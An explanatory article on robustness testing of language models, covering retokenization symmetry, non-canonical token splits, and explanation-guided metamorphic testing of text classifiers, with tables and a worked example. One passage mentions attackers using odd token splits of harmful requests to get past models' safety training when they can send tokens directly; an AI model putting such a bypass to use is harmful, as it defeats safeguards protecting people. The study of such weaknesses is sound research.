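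On HumanEval, prompts with typos did better than retokenized prompts for every value of k, the number of attempts. Typos may have done less damage. A typo changes one letter of a token, while retokenization can break the token into single characters, and Jain and colleagues don't say that they retokenized only the docstring. This is a simpler explanation than their suggestion that visible changes make the model explore more varied solutions. Variety also can't explain why typos did better when k was 1.

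A model may mistake an odd split for a typo. Zheng and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 8B a misspelled word and the correctly spelled word with an odd split, then asked which was misspelled. It chose correctly 56% of the time, not much better than guessing. But when asked to repeat oddly split words, it got 92% right, so it usually recognized the word.

### What the researchers use the symmetry for

Jain and colleagues say a model has retokenization symmetry if it treats all splits of a text alike. They use this idea mainly to study what a model has learnt about the make-up of its tokens, rather than to look for faults.

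In one experiment, OLMo received a Wikipedia passage with odd splits, followed by the same passage with canonical ones, and was told that the two texts were identical. It gave each correct token in the second copy a typical probability of about 94%, compared with about 8% without the first copy, so it could evidently read the odd splits. This ability grew during training, and the model's internal representations of different splits of the same text also became more alike, except in the last layer.

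The remaining differences can also help find correct answers. For some HumanEval problems, an unusual split of the prompt led to a correct program when repeated sampling from the canonical prompt did not. This was rare. In a closer look at five problems with 256 random splits each, only 20 of the 1,280 attempts succeeded. Ordinary sampling also solved more problems overall for the same number of prompt tokens.

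Picking out the correct programs requires HumanEval's tests. Without an oracle, a developer would only know that different splits had produced different programs.

### Wrong answers to sequences that nobody can type

A model is inconsistent if it answers a maths problem correctly with one token split and wrongly with another, since the text did not change. But someone who types "The" into a chat service will never send the model "T" and "he", because the tokenizer always joins them. The wrong answer counts as a fault if the tester is testing the model alone, because the model's input is a token sequence. It does not count as a fault in the whole service, which takes text as input, because the tester bypassed the tokenizer to get it.

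The same question arises in ordinary software. If a square-root function returns nonsense for negative numbers but the rest of the program never passes it one, the defect does no harm until somebody changes the program so that it passes a negative number.

Developers sometimes change a tokenizer after training the model. Ghosh and Jyothi cite work on removing rarely used tokens to save resources and on replacing a tokenizer to suit a new language. Ordinary text can then reach the model split in unfamiliar ways. Ghosh and Jyothi also cite experiments in which attackers chose odd splits of harmful requests to get past a model's safety training. The attacker must send tokens directly, for example by running an openly available model, because a service that accepts only text would restore the canonical split.

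A model can also produce an odd split itself. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) notes that models give every token sequence some probability, usually a small one for non-canonical sequences. If a model writes "T" and then "he", those tokens become part of the input for its next step. But models mostly generate canonical sequences, according to *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025). Dong and Qin turned the output of four models into text and back into tokens. This changed up to 5.2% of the responses, depending on the setting, but never more than 0.08% of the tokens. Even the lowest splitting rate in Jain and colleagues' experiment, 0.2, could change about 250 times as many tokens.

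A related problem occurs in everyday use when a prompt stops partway through a word, as it may when a programmer asks for a completion while typing. The tokenizer has to split the unfinished word, and the model may give the right ending a very low probability. Zheng and colleagues distinguish this problem from reading oddly split text, which models do much better.

Testing a model on a token sequence that users cannot send may also reveal errors in the answers they get. Llama 3.1's tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 8492079913 becomes 849, 207, 991 and 3. Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, as people do with commas, to give 8, 492, 079 and 913. Llama's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

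In a metamorphic test, at least a third of these questions would produce a violation in which the model answered wrongly with the canonical split. The unusual split would have exposed an error that the model makes in normal use. So before dismissing a violation as artificial, a tester should check which of the two answers is wrong.

### Changing the word that mattered most

Chen and Besenk tested small models, each trained for one of three tasks: deciding whether a film review is positive or negative, sorting news by topic, or labelling reports on the software site GitHub as bugs, requests for improvements or questions. The models were DistilBERT, BART-large, and two versions of a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. For source inputs, they used only texts that a model had classified correctly.

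To decide which word to change, Chen and Besenk used attribution, which gives each word a score for its influence on the model's answer. They compared three methods, and the most reliable was occlusion, which hides one word at a time and measures how far the model's confidence in its answer falls:

a(w) = f(x) − f(x without w)

They then changed the text in one of five ways and expected the answer to stay the same. Two of the methods used OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-20b to rewrite the text. One weakened or removed the most influential word, for example by changing "superb" to "good". The other worked in a distracting word, for example by changing "The movie is a masterpiece of cinema" to "The movie is a masterpiece, despite being a disaster to some." The remaining three methods followed fixed rules. They deleted the influential word, put a distracting word at the start, or inserted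 one at a random position. The distracting words came from texts that the tested model had misclassified.

The table gives the average share of variants that changed a model's answer, over all tasks and models. The filter described earlier requires the original and the variant to follow from each other, and rejects variants that are much less natural than the original. The last column shows how often people who checked a sample of variants thought the original label still applied.

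| Change | Answers changed | Changed and passed the filter | Original label still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaken or remove the word (language model) | 7.1% | 4.6% | 90% |
| Delete the word | 7.4% | 1.7% | 74% |
| Work in a distracting word (language model) | 9.4% | 2.8% | 78% |
| Put a distracting word first | 6.0% | 2.2% | 81% |
| Insert a distracting word at random | 4.5% | 1.1% | 81% |

The abstract reports that "explanation-guided" testing finds 2.3 times as many failures that pass the filter as simpler methods do. Most of this advantage comes from the language model's rewriting rather than the explanations. When gpt-oss-20b weakened or removed a word chosen at random, 3.9% of variants still changed the answer and passed the filter, compared with 4.6% for the most influential word. For distracting words, the figures were 2.7% and 2.8%.

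Rewriting is also slow, taking about 4.7 seconds to make and check a variant, compared with 0.22 seconds for a fixed rule. On these averages, deleting words would find a filtered failure about every 13 seconds, and rewriting would find one about every 100 seconds. But rewritten variants read better. People judged 74% of the variants rewritten to weaken or remove a word to be both fluent and correctly labelled, compared with 19% of those made by simply deleting a word.

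### When the influential word is the answer

Suppose two classifiers correctly label the review "A boring film with lovely scenery" as negative, and occlusion shows that "boring" had the most influence on both. A tester deletes that word, which leaves a mildly positive review, "A film with lovely scenery".

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in "negative" before the deletion | 0.94 | 0.99 |
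| Confidence in "negative" after the deletion | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| New answer | Positive (right) | Negative (wrong) |
| Result of the test | Violation | Pass |

The test wrongly reports classifier A, which responded correctly to the change, and wrongly passes classifier B, which still labels the review negative after its only negative word was removed.

Attacks such as BAE have the same problem, because they also start with the most influential words. The better attribution works on a good classifier, the more often it picks a word that the tester can't safely remove. Chen and Besenk's results fit this. Deleting the most influential word changed 13% to 18% of the answers for film reviews, where a single adjective can determine the answer, but no more than 5% for news and GitHub reports.

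The method works much better when the influential word shouldn't affect the model's answer. A model changed the topic it assigned to a headline about European stocks after Chen and Besenk deleted "(AFP)", the name of the news agency. The article was still about stocks, so the model had apparently learnt to associate the agency with a topic.

GitHub reports are harder to interpret. Deleting the word "bug" often made BART-large choose the wrong label, even when the report still included an error message from the program. That is good evidence that the model relied on the word instead of the description. But if a report said only "Bug: no button for exporting files", deleting "Bug" would leave text that could just as well be a feature request.

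Chen and Besenk also analysed 2,320 filtered failures and found that nouns and names made up nearly half of the words responsible. They see this as a sign that models rely too much on topic words. But nouns are very common in headlines and software reports, so many of the words would be nouns even if every kind of word were equally likely to cause a failure.

### How far the safeguards help

The filter should reject "A film with lovely scenery" as a variant of the original review. The original entails the shorter version, but the shorter version doesn't entail the original, because it doesn't say that the film is boring. The entailment score in that direction should be low, but the filter's threshold is so lenient that a small mistake by the entailment model could let the variant through.

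The human check is somewhat reassuring, but it covered a general sample of variants, not only those that had changed a model's answer. Invalid variants are probably more common among those that changed an answer, as in the AEON study, and the published figures don't show what share of the filtered failures are real.

In their discussion of limitations, Chen and Besenk are careful to call the results "verified candidate robustness failures" rather than confirmed errors. A better safeguard would be for people to label a sample of the 2,320 failures without seeing the original label or the model's answer. This would measure the false alarms directly, and with a sample of a few hundred texts it would take less work than their existing check.

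None of these safeguards would detect classifier B's error. The filter can only discard tests, and Chen and Besenk examined failures, so a model that wrongly keeps its answer goes unnoticed. A tester could catch it by using the rejected variants in a second test. If a person confirms that deleting "boring" makes the review positive, the variant becomes a valid test in which the answer should change, and classifier B fails because its answer stays the same.
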